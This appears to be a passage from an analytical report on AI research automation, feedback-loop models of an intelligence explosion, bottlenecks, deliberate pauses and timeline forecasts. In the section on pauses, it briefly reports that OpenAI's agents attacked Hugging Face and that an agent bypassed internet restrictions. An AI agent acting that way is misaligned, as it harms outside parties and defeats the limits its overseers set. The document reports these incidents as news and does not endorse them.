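| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |

With *r* at 2, the doublings become so short that infinitely many would fit into 21 months, which is impossible in practice. Growth can be faster than exponential without heading towards infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that the latter can happen only if the time for one trip around the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. This condition is demanding, because outsiders think a large training run takes three to four months. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson answer that more efficient software would also shorten training runs and experiments.

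Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency doubles about every six months, probably faster than research effort has grown, so they think *r* is likely above one. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes *r* exactly one.

People still direct most AI research, so doubling AI's efficiency currently adds much less than a doubling of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this with another term, which we can call *u*: the proportion by which one more ECI point raises research productivity. The acceleration sustains itself if

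*r* · 6.5 · *u* > 1

With *r* at one, *u* must be at least 15% for the loop to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues used engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to roughly estimate that *u* has been 9% since coding agents appeared, which makes the left side of the formula about 0.6. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

This conclusion depends heavily on how fast software improves. The estimates they collected give the following values, if research effort triples each year:

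| Software progress per year | *r* | *u* needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining of small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining of the largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (the whole development process) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (the whole development process) | 2.1 | 7% |

On the highest estimate, a *u* of 9% would already be enough. But research effort may now be more than tripling each year, which would lower *r*. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

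In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues estimate that less than a doubling would be enough. Technical workers told METR (2026) that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. ECI rose by about 15 points over a year, so *u* would be about 3%. That is a fifth of the 15% needed, which puts the survey result near the lower end of Naam's range. However, these workers may benefit less from AI than researchers at a leading developer do.

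Even a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can speed up progress. If the loop's strength is *s*, and outside inputs such as staff and chips keep growing at their old rates, software progress eventually settles at 1/(1 − *s*) times the pace it would have without the loop. If *s* is 0.6, progress is 2.5 times as fast. So the doubled pace METR found at Anthropic is compatible with a loop that would fade if the outside inputs stopped growing.

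More capable AI also brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues include this second feedback loop in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity, or growth towards infinity, within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change this result if task automation advances fast enough.

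### What could run short

AI will probably help with some parts of training much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts that may then stall. Suppose two steps of training each use half the compute and AI can improve only one. Making that step 10 times as efficient makes the whole process 1.8 times as efficient, but making it 100 times as efficient raises this only to 1.98, because the other step still uses as much compute as before. Some methods also have a natural limit. A program that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double its speed. The recent acceleration could be such a spurt, and the first year or so of data would look much the same whether or not it was.

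Software does not always keep improving. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis of many classes of algorithm over several decades. For large problems, almost half had barely become more efficient, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency more than once a year on average. Language models have so far been among the fast-improving kinds of software.

Data may also run short. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) describes the third report of AI100, a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. The 12 panellists wrote in November 2026 that developers were running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for the strongest models cost too much. They expect progress to continue, with smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning driving the next phase. Cunningham and colleagues cite research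 suggesting that most algorithmic progress helps models make better use of data, which would ease the shortage.

Chips and electricity limit how fast compute can grow. The world's AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that pace, it would be more than 100 times as large after four years. More efficient chips could supply only part of that increase. The AI100 panel says data centres are already straining energy and water supplies, and that AI "is not yet paying its way". American voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

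METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. But Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion. Two of the economists behind the feedback model wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the evidence for any single bottleneck was not overwhelming, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

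A bottleneck could also hold back only some abilities. AI could become much better at making training more efficient, a task where a computer can check the result, but fail to improve at other work for lack of suitable data. Software progress would then accelerate while the abilities most employers need levelled off.

### Stopping by choice

Developers and governments can also stop progress on purpose. A deliberate pause would look like a plateau on a chart of the best scores, but it is not strictly one, because effort stops too.

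OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reports that the company halted part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026), OpenAI then announced a broader pause in training its most capable models.

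If the time horizon doubles every four months, a two-week pause would leave it 8% below trend, far too little to notice given METR's usual error of a factor of two. A one-year pause would leave it at an eighth of trend. But a pause by one company may not flatten the frontier series at all, because its competitors can continue.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, therefore called on all frontier developers to slow down together. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and US President Donald Trump disagreed. As Chan and Huamani point out, he made the call on 12 September 2026, during METR's assessment of Anthropic, so his own company was speeding up at the time.

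A pause may also delay progress without reducing it in the long run. If developers keep building data centres and testing ideas on small models during the pause, they could catch up quickly afterwards, as OpenAI may have done with pretraining in 2026.

### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the fastest progress. In the group's update of 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

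The group used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher could arrive. One extrapolates "research taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth testing.

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating self-reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolating how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
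| Extrapolating the growing productivity gain per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple feedback model that assumes *r* is high enough | 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These methods are less independent than they look, because most rely on recent progress at Anthropic or on people's own estimates of their productivity. The February date is especially fragile. Less than three months earlier, even under the most aggressive version of the group's full model, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November was under 4%. Keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate therefore selects the model's most extreme settings. The forecast is too early if METR's estimate is too high, and selecting runs does not correct errors in the model itself. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up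 in May, the predicted date moved later.

In August the AI Futures Project had shortened its timelines only slightly, but in the November update Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of one arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless people had acted to slow progress. He also thinks the forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already said how fast they were moving.

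A much larger panel expects slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 of AI experts, the general public and "superforecasters", people with a strong forecasting record. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047.

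The panel's forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon imply a sharp slowdown. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, a doubling about every seven months, but did not expect eight hours until 2030. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes only one and a quarter doublings, so the doubling time would lengthen to between two and a half and just over three years. These forecasts are separate medians, so they may not reflect any one expert's view. If the horizon instead keeps doubling every four months, it will pass eight hours in 2027.

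Few forecasters give a probability for a slowdown, and none of the forecasts here includes one for models becoming less capable. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict how panellists would describe progress at the end of 2030. On average, experts expected 28% of panellists to choose a "slow" scenario and 23% a "rapid" one. But the slow scenario still included useful AI assistants, so 28% is not the probability of a plateau.

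The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, an expert review backed by about 30 countries, describes everything from a plateau to rapid acceleration as possible. An interim update had leaned towards continued progress. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) thought improvement more likely than a plateau because the gains of 2025 had come largely without bigger training runs. Naam also expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology has, but he sees no sign of a sudden explosion.

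### How earlier forecasts turned out

AI capability kept rising after late 2024, when many commentators said that scaling had stalled. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) notes that the best 50% time horizon rose from 41 minutes to 2 hours 53 minutes in the following year. Most users did not notice, because earlier models already answered ordinary questions well enough and the largest gains were in coding. The commentators were partly right about OpenAI, whose loss record later showed that its pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

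*A Bear Case*, an essay from early 2025, forecast diminishing returns in more detail. It predicted that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 even less than GPT-4.5 had on GPT-4, and that GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 would continue the pattern. Instead, the ECI score rose by 17 points from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The essay had already dismissed such gains as "meaningless benchmark jumps", which makes this prediction hard to refute. Its claim that reinforcement learning would not carry over to tasks without easily checked answers has held up better so far, since METR still found models weak at work that needs judgement.

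The same essay's short-term prediction about mathematics was too optimistic. It predicted that AI would beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2025, but Bengio and colleagues put the best score at about 25% that October. Less than a year later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of the hardest problems, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). The essay had warned that its other predictions might fail if AI solved mathematics.

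Expert panels have mostly underestimated progress on tests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier study in which both groups had been too pessimistic about three benchmarks. Gizmodo reports that in 2022 experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025. The 2026 panel's forecast for the end of the year nearly came true while the survey was still open, when METR gave Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. (The later figure is about four hours.)

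The best-known forecast of acceleration is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises it, coding agents would greatly speed up AI research in 2027 and lead to superintelligence by early 2028. The group later scored overall progress at 65% of the predicted pace but AI's contribution to research at only 17% of the predicted level, according to a discussion on Second Thoughts. In November 2026 the group calculated from METR's report that this contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large change between estimates suggests that nobody can yet measure AI's contribution well.

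More cautious forecasters were wrong about it too. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* described it as unlikely.
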